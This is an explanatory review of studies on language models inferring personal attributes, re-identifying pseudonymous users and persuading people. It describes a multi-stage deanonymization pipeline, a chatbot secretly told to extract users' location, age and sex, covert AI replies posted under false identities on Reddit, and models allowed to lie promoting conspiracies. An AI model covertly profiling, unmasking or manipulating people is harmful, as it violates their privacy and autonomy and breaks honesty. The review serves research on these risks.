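### Replacing real users with invented ones

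Staab and colleagues never released their Reddit dataset, because it would have been a public list of strangers' private attributes. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a replacement, SynthPAI, which contains no real people. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles covering the same eight attributes and described how each person would write. Language models then played these people in 103 simulated Reddit threads. In each round, a character might reply to an earlier comment, and was more likely to choose comments near the top of the thread and conversations it had already joined. The prompts also let characters disagree, since chat models otherwise tend to agree with everyone.

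This produced 7,823 comments. A model labeled which attributes a reader could infer from each comment, and people reviewed and corrected its labels. The team then combined the labels for each character and kept only those that matched the original profile, which left 1,110 labels. People asked to tell the comments from real ones did barely better than chance. Yukhymenko and colleagues repeated the earlier study's main experiments on 18 models using these comments and reached the same conclusions as on the real data.

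SynthPAI's big advantage is that its comments were new, so the models in that study could not have memorised them, though a model trained since the dataset's release might have. The truth about each character is also known for certain.

But the clues in SynthPAI reflect a language model's idea of how people reveal themselves. The prompts told the characters to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the attributes outright, which real people have no reason to do. SynthPAI may therefore have a milder form of the problem Garg found in the probing experiments, where the invented users' wording gave them away. Discarding labels that did not match the profile also removes cases where the writing misled its readers, such as a 24-year-old man who sounds like a pensioner. Real forums include such people, and a model that profiles them will get them wrong. This makes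 SynthPAI better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would be right about a real person.

### Looking people up and asking them questions

In all of these tests, the researchers chose the text and gave it to the model, but a model with web access can find the text itself. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only a username on X and asked for the person's age group, gender, socioeconomic status and political orientation. Both models are now several generations old. The accounts belonged to 1,384 people who had given this information in a 2018 survey.

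Neither model refused to look up the accounts, and both were more than 50% accurate on every attribute, except for o3 on politics. Alizadeh and colleagues call this substantially above random chance, since most of the questions had three or four possible answers. But random chance is too low a bar, because some of the answers were broad. The researchers had merged "lower middle", "middle" and "upper middle" class into one answer, and everyone from "somewhat liberal" to "somewhat conservative" into another. One of the four age groups ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the survey was 33. Always answering "middle class", "moderate" and "adult" could easily have scored above 50% too.

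The same team also created 48 fake accounts with invented owners to find out which parts of a profile the models used. X suspended 21 of them. The models still answered questions about the suspended accounts, although only a name and a picture were visible, and they were about as accurate on gender and politics as they were for the working accounts. This is weak evidence because there were so few accounts, but it suggests that some of what looks like inference from people's writing comes from their first names and photographs. Models may also answer without any evidence. A Mistral model guessed people's attributes, but when the researchers asked it to explain its choice, it replied that it could not access individual accounts.

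A chatbot can also get information by asking for it. Staab and colleagues simulated this with two copies of GPT-4. One played a friendly chatbot secretly instructed to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex, and the other played a user instructed not to reveal any of this. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed right 59.2% of the time. It did best on sex, at 67.9%, but random guessing would score 50% if half the simulated users were women. It got the location right 60.3% of the time, which is much harder to do by chance. A simulated user is a poor stand-in for a real person, who might notice the questions getting odd or might willingly say where they live.

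The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran games in which 16,000 participants talked to AI systems that were trying to get secret information out of them (Gausen, 2025, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*). Participants had an incentive to share nothing if they thought they were talking to an AI. Gausen calls the systems "superhuman" but gives no success rates and does not describe the human players they outdid. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary of two years of studies with over 80,000 participants, also includes findings on inference.

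These games measure more than attribute inference. The model chooses its questions, so a high score could come from noticing clues in the answers or from persuading people to say more than they meant to.

### From a description to a name

A few facts beyond age and city are often enough to identify someone. Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify the real person behind a pseudonymous account.

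Researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. A second model, with web search, tried to work out who the person was. It named the right person for 226 users and the wrong one for 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

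The model's precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90% (226 of 251). Its recall, the share of all the users that it correctly identified, was 67% (226 of 338). A model that answers only when it is nearly certain will usually have higher precision but lower recall, because it makes fewer mistakes but also identifies fewer people. Precision matters most to people whom the model might name by mistake.

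To study the process at a larger scale, Lermen and colleagues replaced the open web with a fixed pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account in the pool. The method has four stages. The first extracts facts that might identify someone, such as their profession, interests and history, and summarizes them in a short description. The second searches the pool for accounts with similar descriptions. In the third, a model compares the most similar candidates in detail and picks one or none. The fourth gives each match a confidence score so the attacker can discard doubtful ones.

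At 99% precision, the full method found 45.1% of the people, while similarity search alone found 4.4%. A classical method, adapted from one used to identify Netflix users from their film ratings, found 0.1%. It represents each person as a checklist of 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, and gives more weight to rare ones. The checklist omits almost everything that makes a person recognisable in a forum post, so much of the improvement comes from being able to use ordinary prose.

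The people in these tests were easier to find than most. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page from their forum profile isn't trying to hide, and has probably also written freely about their job and projects. Those details remain after the link is removed. A whistleblower using a throwaway account would leave fewer clues and might add false ones. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall would probably be lower for such people, but argue that a well-calibrated attack should make no more false matches on them, because it can abstain.

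Precision also depends on how many of the people being sought are in the pool in the first place. In the LinkedIn test, all of them were. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for other cases:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of people who have a match in the pool. TPR is the share of those people whom the attack identifies correctly, and FMR is the share whom it matches to the wrong account. FPIR is the share of people without a match whom it still links to an account. Suppose TPR is 45% and both error rates are 0.5%. If everyone has a match, precision, the share of the attack's identifications that are correct, is 99%. If only one person in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 47%.

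An attacker can respond by raising the confidence threshold. Lermen and colleagues calculate that, on a set of Reddit profiles, their method could still identify about 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had one. This estimate is less reliable than the others. To keep 90% precision when matches are that rare, the attack could make a false match for only about one in a million of the people without one. The test included about 5,000 such people, too few to confirm a rate that low. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the test would still find no false matches more often than not, but precision would be under 10%. The researchers warn that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

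Those Reddit profiles came from a different kind of test, which didn't rely on people who had linked their accounts. The researchers split each user's comments into two sets, a year apart, and treated them as two accounts. With 10,000 candidates, the full method correctly matched about a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision. In another test, they separated users' comments in a general film forum from those in several specialised ones, and used only the films each person had reviewed. The method matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision. Users who mentioned more films were much easier to match. At 90% precision, the method matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. These tests may also be too easy, because one person's comments will usually resemble each other more than the comments on two accounts that they deliberately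 keep apart.

The most realistic test, though one of the smallest, drew on interviews that Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI. It was realistic because the scientists had not linked the interviews to their identities, and Anthropic had removed some details to protect them. Lermen and colleagues ran their web-searching model on 33 of the interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. The model named 11 people. The researchers judged 9 of the names to be correct, but they could not confirm this with certainty and did not publish any names.

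### Did the models infer, or remember?

All the Reddit comments in Staab and colleagues' study came from Pushshift, the archive that also supplied the posts in Dolma. The models may well have trained on the same comments that the study used to test them. If the models had memorised those comments along with other facts about the people who wrote them, the study would overstate how well they could profile someone whose writing was not in their training data.

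Staab and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the comments. They gave each model the first part of the 720 comments that had at least 100 tokens, and compared its continuations with the real next 50 tokens. They inspected every close match by hand. Across all the models they tested, they found two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme, all of which appear many times online. They couldn't run this test on the Claude models because they had limited access to them.

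The models were therefore not reproducing the comments verbatim. The check can't rule out that a model retained some association between a comment's subject and its author without retaining the wording. It also excluded the shorter comments, which were the large majority.

Other results make it unlikely that memory explains most of the ability. *Language Models Model Us* repeated its gender test on school essays published too recently for GPT-3.5 to have trained on them. Accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, but the paper notes that this may be only because pupils writing on set topics say less about themselves than people on a dating site. The models in the SynthPAI study had not seen the comments before either.

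With re-identification, it is harder to tell inference from memory, because the model may have learned about the person during training. In an extreme example, *Language Models Model Us* reports that the version of GPT-4 without post-training could name Gwern, a prolific pseudonymous essayist, as the author of a 300-word comment with 92% confidence. It could do this only because its training data included Gwern's name and writing, an advantage it would not have with someone who had written little online.

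Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit but not on LinkedIn profiles. There is reason to doubt that memory played a large part in the LinkedIn test, because the model is given descriptions of both accounts and can compare them without remembering either. Lermen and colleagues also argue against memorisation on the grounds that models matched accounts better when they reasoned for longer. This is weaker evidence, since a model might use the extra time to remember more. In the LinkedIn test, longer reasoning also made a clear difference only at the strictest threshold, where recall rose from 36.0% to 45.1%, and it didn't help at all at 90% precision.

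If the models mostly infer, none of these studies can identify what they learned to do it from. The closest to a controlled comparison is between two sizes of Llama 2. Meta trained the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions on the same data, and the larger one scored fifteen points higher on the Reddit profiles, so a larger model gets more out of the same training text. The comparison doesn't show how much worse either version would do if that text contained no posts.

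One of Staab and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests that some of the knowledge models need to infer personal facts has little to do with how people write. They gave GPT-4 rows from US census data for New York, with no prose, and asked it to predict one attribute from a few others, such as income from occupation, area, sex, marital status and citizenship. When predicting income, gender and place of birth, it nearly matched classifiers trained on about 100,000 census records. A model could learn from newspapers, textbooks or government statistics that surgeons earn more than cleaners, then use that to guess someone's income after inferring their job from their comments.

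Posts in the training data may matter more for the first step, inferring the job. Most of the tests use social media text, which would favour a model trained on it, but the results on dating profiles and school essays show that the ability extends to other kinds of text. Training a model without Reddit data and testing it on the same 520 profiles would measure how much the posts contribute.

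## Does training on social network data improve that inference?

Several research groups have trained models on posts and then measured how well they infer facts about people. Most took a finished model and trained it further, which takes far less compute than pretraining two models, one with posts and one without. To isolate the effect of the posts, researchers need to give the model the same test, with the same text about each person, before and after the extra training. Few of the experiments include that comparison.

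The best known is HaRT (Human-aware Recurrent Transformer), a modified GPT-2 that Soni and colleagues built in 2022 for human language modelling. GPT-2 was a good starting point because its original training data had no dedicated source of social network posts. The researchers then trained HaRT on posts from about 100,000 people, half of them Facebook users and half Twitter users.

### How HaRT carries information between posts

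GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at a time, but Soni and colleagues estimate that an average Twitter user's posts run to more than 12,000. This is why HaRT reads the posts in blocks and carries information from one block to the next in a list of numbers, the user state. It works like this:

1. The user state starts as an average computed from the posts of more than 500 people in the training data, so HaRT begins with a typical user.
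2. Each block passes through GPT-2's twelve layers. In the second layer, the user state influences how much weight each token gives to the tokens before it. The same words can then lead to different predictions for different people.
3. After each block, HaRT updates the user state from the output of the eleventh layer.
4. HaRT repeats this with the next block, for up to eight blocks per person in training.

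The update in the third step is:

U(i) = tanh(W1 × U(i−1) + W2 × H(i))

Here U(i−1) is the old state and H(i) is the eleventh layer's output for block *i*. W1 and W2 are tables of weights, learned in training, that control what HaRT keeps from the old state and what it adds from the new block. The tanh function keeps each number between −1 and 1, so the state doesn't grow as HaRT processes more blocks.

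To estimate someone's age, HaRT averages their user states and applies a linear formula to the result. The researchers fitted this formula, and adjusted the part of HaRT that handles the user state, using data from about 57,000 Facebook users who had reported their ages.

### What each comparison measures

Soni and colleagues first tested how well the models predicted words in posts by 2,000 people who were not in the training data. They measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 50 is as uncertain as one choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 with no further training scored 116.4. A GPT-2 trained on the same collection of posts, but one post at a time and without linking posts to their authors, scored 48.5. HaRT scored 26.1.

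The drop from 116.4 to 48.5, or 0.88 nats, measures the effect of training on posts. Much of it probably comes from learning how people write online, with hashtags, abbreviations and missing punctuation. A model can learn this without learning which kinds of people write what. The further drop to 26.1, or 0.62 nats, measures the combined effect of linking posts by author and giving the model more context, because the unlinked model processed each post separately and so had much less text to work from.

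HaRT also seems to have learned a little about particular people. Its perplexity was 57% of the unlinked model's on posts by people who were not in its training data, and 51% on new posts by people who were.

The tests of personal inference compared only the two models that had trained on posts. The correlation between estimated and true age was 0.839 for the unlinked model and 0.868 for HaRT, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squared, these correlations mean that the estimates accounted for 70% of the variation in age with the unlinked model and 75% with HaRT. For openness, a personality trait that includes being receptive to new ideas, the correlation rose from 0.521 to 0.619, after a correction for the questionnaire's unreliability.

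Both models had trained on the same posts, so these gains come from HaRT's author-aware design, not from the presence of social network data. The gains also can't be credited to author-aware training alone, because HaRT had an advantage during the test. It combined a person's posts before estimating their age, while the unlinked model made a separate estimate from each post and averaged them. Measuring what the posts contributed would have required fitting the original GPT-2 to the same age data, and the researchers report no such result.

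An older result suggests that GPT-2 without the extra training on posts might have done nearly as well as the unlinked model. In 2014, Sap and colleagues used no language model and instead gave each word in a list a weight for how strongly it indicates age. Their method reached a correlation of 0.831, only 0.008 below the GPT-2 trained on millions of posts. Most of the accuracy on this test therefore seems to come from having data on tens of thousands of people with known ages. On openness, an earlier system designed specifically to assess personality scored 0.626, about the same as HaRT.

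The age and openness tests used the same kind of Facebook data as half of HaRT's training text, so the results don't show whether HaRT would do as well on emails or school essays.

Soni and colleagues tested a version of HaRT that skipped the training on posts, but only on two other tasks, judging whether a tweet is positive or negative and judging its author's stance on a topic such as abortion. Skipping the training cut the score from 78.3 to 63.5 on the first task and from 71.1 to 66.3 on the second. These drops overstate the benefit of training on posts, because the version without it still had HaRT's modified second layer. That layer's attention weights started out random, which damaged the underlying GPT-2.

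On the same two tasks, BERTweet, a model pretrained on a large collection of tweets, scored 77.9 for sentiment and 68.8 for stance, slightly below HaRT and slightly above the unlinked GPT-2. A person's stance on abortion is a personal fact, but the comparison includes no similar model pretrained on other text, so it doesn't measure how much pretraining on tweets helps a model infer stance. It also doesn't measure this for age or personality, because BERTweet wasn't tested on them.

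### Adding facts about the authors

A follow-up, *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024), tested whether information about users helps during training by having HaRT predict each Facebook user's age as well as their words. The correlation between predicted and true age rose from 0.868 to 0.890. After further training on openness scores, this model reached 0.658 on openness, compared with 0.619 for HaRT and 0.643 for a model that had trained on openness from the start.

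The extra training made the model worse at predicting words, with a perplexity of 31.8 compared with 28.2 for HaRT on the same test. Predicting people's words and inferring facts about them are related, but getting better at one doesn't always help with the other. The improvement in inferring age also depended on age labels, which ordinary pretraining data rarely includes, though a platform that knows its users' ages could add them.

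The follow-up also shows that the overall correlation can be high even when accuracy within an age group is poor. Half of the 5,000 test users were in the two youngest groups, under 18 and 18 to 21. HaRT's correlation was only 0.22 among those under 18 and 0.11 among those over 45. Correlations tend to be lower within a narrow age range, but these are low enough to suggest that HaRT was mostly separating teenagers from adults. Training on age labels raised the two correlations to 0.39 and 0.21.

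Soni and colleagues then tested the models on text from outside social networks. Each model had to predict from one review on the site TrustPilot whether the writer was under 35 or over 45. Guessing would score about 50. HaRT scored 64.3 and the unlinked GPT-2 scored 63.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. A BERT model (an older type of language model) trained further on blogs with age labels, but not on Facebook or Twitter posts, scored 64.1. HaRT had no earlier writing by the reviewers, so it lost its main advantage. The version of HaRT trained on age labels, which had helped on Facebook, scored only 62.6 here.

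### Repeating the experiment with a larger model

In 2026, Soni and colleagues repeated the experiment with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is about 65 times the size of GPT-2's smallest version. This time they included the missing comparison by testing Llama without further training, Llama trained further on separate documents, and Llama trained further on the same documents grouped by author. The first two differ only in the added text, and the last two only in how the researchers arranged it.

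The models had to infer bloggers' ages and sort the bloggers into five occupations: student, technology, arts, education, and communications and media. In the first set of tests, the researchers kept each model's weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on its activations. Occupation scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

| Model | How it read the blogs | Occupation | Age (correlation) |
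|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Llama | One post at a time | 47.5 | 0.826 |
| With added text | One post at a time | 50.6 | 0.835 |
| Untouched Llama | Posts together | 53.6 | 0.853 |
| With added text | Posts together | 54.0 | 0.855 |
| With added text, grouped by author | Posts together | 54.7 | 0.858 |

Training on social network text helped when the models read one post at a time. But letting the original Llama read a person's posts together helped about twice as much on occupation and three times as much on age. When the models read the posts together, the added training raised the occupation score by only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and the age correlation by 0.002. Grouping the training text by author added little more.

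The researchers then fine-tuned all three models for each task. The age correlations were 0.916, 0.915 and 0.916, so the added text no longer made any difference. On occupation, the author-grouped model beat Llama without the added text by 5.2 points, but when the researchers repeated the runs with two other random seeds, the gaps were 1.1 and 0.5 points.

Even the small gains can't be attributed to social networks. Reddit and Twitter supplied 27% of the added text. The researchers repeated the posts from both networks, along with the blogs, three times in training, so the two networks made up a little under half of the text used in training. The blogs came from the same collection as the test, so the models trained on the kind of writing they were tested on, and perhaps on posts by some of the same people.

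The experiment may also understate what more posts could do. To save computing power, the researchers trained only about 0.17% of the model's parameters. They added 889 million tokens of text, compared with the 15 trillion in Llama's pretraining. Those 15 trillion tokens may well have included posts already. If so, the experiment measures only the effect of adding a few more, and the first few billion tokens of posts could have had a much larger effect.

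### Recognising the same author elsewhere

The evidence that Reddit data helps is stronger for re-identification. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) describes models trained to convert a set of texts into 512 numbers, so that two sets by the same person get similar numbers and sets by different people don't. Given some of a person's writing, such a model can search a large pool for more texts by that person.

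The researchers trained one model on comments by a million Reddit users, one on Amazon reviews by 100,000 people, and one on fan fiction by about 25,000. They then tested each model on all three kinds of text. The table shows how often the right author was among a model's top eight candidates.

| Training text | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Amazon | Tested on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6% | 68.9% | 41.6% |
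| Amazon | 23.7% | 82.5% | 36.4% |
| Fan fiction | 12.1% | 28.9% | 50.9% |

The Reddit model did over 80% as well on Amazon reviews and fan fiction as the models trained on those texts. The Amazon model was only 36% as good as the Reddit model at finding Reddit users, and the fan fiction model was only 18% as good. Adding Reddit data to the Amazon data also raised the score on Amazon by 2.3 points, and adding it to the fan fiction raised the score on fan fiction by 6.6 points.

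Part of the advantage is size. When Rivera Soto and colleagues cut the Reddit data to 100,000 authors, the same number as for Amazon, the Reddit model's score on fan fiction fell to 36.7%, almost level with the Amazon model's 36.4%. But size can't be the whole explanation, because enlarging the Amazon data to 250,000 and then 500,000 authors improved that model's score by only about one point each time. The researchers suggest that Reddit data also helps because its users write about a wider range of topics. If someone reviews only camera lenses, a model can recognise them by the topic, which doesn't help when they write a story. Training a model to recognise the same person across threads about football, cooking and tax is more likely to teach it their habits of style.

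Later work partly supports this. *Layered Insights* (2025) used an improved design and found 64% of Reddit users when Reddit was one of its two training sources, compared with 30% when the two sources were Amazon and fan fiction. The advantage of training on Reddit was less consistent in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025), where models judged whether two texts had the same author. On Amazon reviews, a Reddit-trained model scored 0.81 and a model trained on fan fiction scored 0.75. On fan fiction, the Reddit-trained model scored 0.71 and an Amazon-trained model scored 0.72. On posts from Pikabu, a Russian site, the Reddit-trained model scored 0.62, slightly worse than a simple comparison of grammatical features.

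A model that is better at recognising authors isn't necessarily better at inferring facts about them. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on tests of writing style. A Reddit-trained model scored 77 on recognising individual authors, compared with 68 for DeBERTa, a general language model with no special training on authorship, but the two scored almost the same on demographic tests (35.3 and 35.4). The best demographic score, 41, came from a model trained to recognise authors across social media, blogs and books. That could be because its training text was varied, or because some of the benchmark's demographic datasets consist of blogs.

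A smaller comparison in *STEB* comes closer to changing only the data. The researchers scored texts by their distinctive words and phrases, using either Reddit or general web text to judge how distinctive each one was. The demographic score was 31.7 with either source. But the method uses the Reddit data only to count how common words are, so it can't benefit from anything subtler in the posts.

### Do small models predict what large ones will do?

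The gains in these small models are a poor guide to the gains in large general ones. Fitting a classifier to thousands of people with known ages is also a very different test from asking a chatbot to guess a stranger's age. Soni and colleagues also tried the second test, giving the chat version of Llama 3.1 a person's blog posts and asking for their age. Its answers had a correlation of only 0.145 with the true age, compared with 0.853 for a classifier fitted to the ordinary version's activations. Those activations evidently contained a lot of information about age that the chat version did not use in its answers. For a model like this, better post-training or a better prompt could improve the guesses far more than extra posts in pretraining.

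Comparing existing large models doesn't answer the question either. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Privacy of LLMs* that models pretrained on more tokens generally inferred more personal facts from a set of invented conversations. But the models also differed in design and training method, and the researchers say they can't attribute the differences in inference to the amount of data alone.

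The authorship results are more likely to hold for large models, because general training has not made specialised training redundant. In a small search for matching authors, Rivera Soto and colleagues found that a Reddit-trained model ranked the right person first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while using less than a 750th of the computation. But the Reddit-trained model learned from comments labelled by author, and corpora such as Dolma omit these labels. The authorship results are therefore a better guide to what a platform could achieve with its own linked data than to what a general model gains from ordinary Reddit text.

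## How persuasive are language models, and what makes them so?

Persuasion can't be scored against a correct answer the way a guess about someone's age can, so researchers compare people who talked to a persuasive chatbot with a control group. They assign people to the groups at random so that the groups are alike on average beforehand.

Studies usually measure persuasion by asking participants to rate their agreement with a statement, such as one about a government policy, from 0 to 100. Some participants then talk to a model instructed to argue for the statement, while a control group talks about something else or has no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the first group ends at 52 and the control group at 43. The effect is 9 points, which is the first group's 12-point rise minus the 3 points the control group rose without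 anyone trying to persuade it.

An easier method is to ask people how convincing they find an argument. These ratings are weaker evidence, because readers may call an argument convincing because it is well written or because they already agreed with it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, describes a case where the two methods gave different results. OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments on r/ChangeMyView topics at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum, the accounts they used reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds. The accounts also used false identities, which may explain some of the difference.

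### Scale, post-training and prompts

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three randomized experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and most of the models moved people by about 10 points on the 0 to 100 scale.

The researchers tested a series of changes to see which made a model more persuasive. The table shows the persuasive effect without each change and how many points the change added.

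| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.59 | 10.6 (the best models) |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.62 |
| Reward model, added to open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, added to commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.34 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The first row comes from a line fitted across models of very different sizes. Larger models were more persuasive even when the researchers gave them the same post-training. But the two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute that difference to post-training, although outsiders can't examine OpenAI's methods.

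They also tried two kinds of post-training of their own. In the first, they fine-tuned models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least twelve candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

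With a reward model choosing among its replies, a Llama model with eight billion parameters was at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The reward model didn't change the chatbot itself, so the small model could evidently write persuasive replies but not identify them. The researchers report that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%.

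Each prompt gave the model one of eight instructions. One just said to be as persuasive as possible, and others asked for storytelling, for arguments framed in the listener's own moral values, or for "deep canvassing", a technique from door-to-door campaigning. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral framing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. The experiment tested these techniques only with chatbots, so they may still work well for human canvassers.

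### How much of it is information?

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, explains much of this pattern. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

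Information density, measured by counting claims, accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had post-trained. That leaves room for other causes. The reward model, for example, raised the open models' persuasiveness by 2.32 points but added only about 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those would produce about a third of a point, so the replies it chose must have been better in some way that counting claims doesn't capture.

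The researchers also did not randomise the number of claims by itself. A prompt that asks for facts may change a chatbot's tone or how confident it sounds, as well as the number of claims it makes.

The extra claims were less often true. Overall, 81% of the claims passed an automated fact-check that the researchers had compared with professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims passed, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The reward model also made the open models slightly less accurate.

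But falsehood doesn't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to supply more and more facts runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material.

That explanation fits policy debates, where both sides have plenty of true things to say, but it works less well when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote a conspiracy theory. So an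 accuracy rule limits some kinds of persuasion, even if it would barely hinder a campaigner for a higher minimum wage.

### Champion debaters and canvassers

If the models' main advantage is supplying information quickly, they should beat people who know how to argue, but lose that advantage when they have to write at human speed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants discussed an issue by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders could earn prizes of up to £1,000.

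| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. But no human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

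The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The coached debaters made about 50% more claims, but their one-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The AI lost this lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI normally wrote 294 words in less than a second. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied exactly with the coached debaters.

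This is better evidence for the role of information than the correlation in the earlier study, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. But the limit cut length and speed together, and participants who talked to the slower AI felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, in addition to saying they had learned less and heard weaker arguments. The tie also shows that a model can match elite debaters who have spent hours studying it, even without producing more text than they do.

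In the last experiment, either the AI or a canvasser from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch objects that people might behave differently with larger sums, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the stakes were low.

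Most of the persuasion wore off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the researchers recontacted participants from the debater and canvasser experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations from either the AI or the humans.

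### Does it help to know the person?

The 0.43 points for personalisation in the 2025 study seem hard to reconcile with a well-known earlier result. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts raised by 81.2% the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent.

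That figure compares GPT-4 with a human opponent who had no personal facts, so it combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9% compared with the same human opponents. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so giving GPT-4 the facts raised the odds by roughly 49%.

Even this smaller number is uncertain. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported that the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 was statistically significant, but in September 2026 their *Author Correction* reported a calculation error. The corrected estimate of the difference is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, far too few to detect an effect of half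 a point on a 100-point scale. The small effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study fits within Salvi and colleagues' range, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The true effects could also differ because the two studies used different kinds of conversation. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. A debater with that little room has to pick one or two arguments, and knowing that the other person is a retired teacher might help it pick the right ones. A chatbot that makes 25 claims doesn't need to choose as carefully, since one of them may appeal to a retired teacher anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why more claims persuade more people, though neither study tests it.

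Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study also had to argue for a randomly assigned side. They tended to move towards that side in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal facts about them. Some of GPT-4's apparent success may therefore come from preventing people from persuading themselves of their assigned side. Such self-persuasion hardly arises when people just chat about their own views.

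Other experiments also find little benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, discuss an earlier study in which political messages were no more persuasive when fitted to people's demographics. They stress that an effect might still appear with better models or methods. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had AI talk to 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Conversations tailored to participants' values reduced those beliefs about as much as conversations tailored with information.

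In both versions of that last experiment, however, the AI responded to the particular claim that the participant had described. A chatbot with no profile of its user can likewise respond to the reasons the user gives, or infer facts about the user from their messages. The 0.43 points measure what the model gained from information supplied in advance, beyond what it learned in conversation. They don't show that a chatbot could ignore the person and be equally persuasive.

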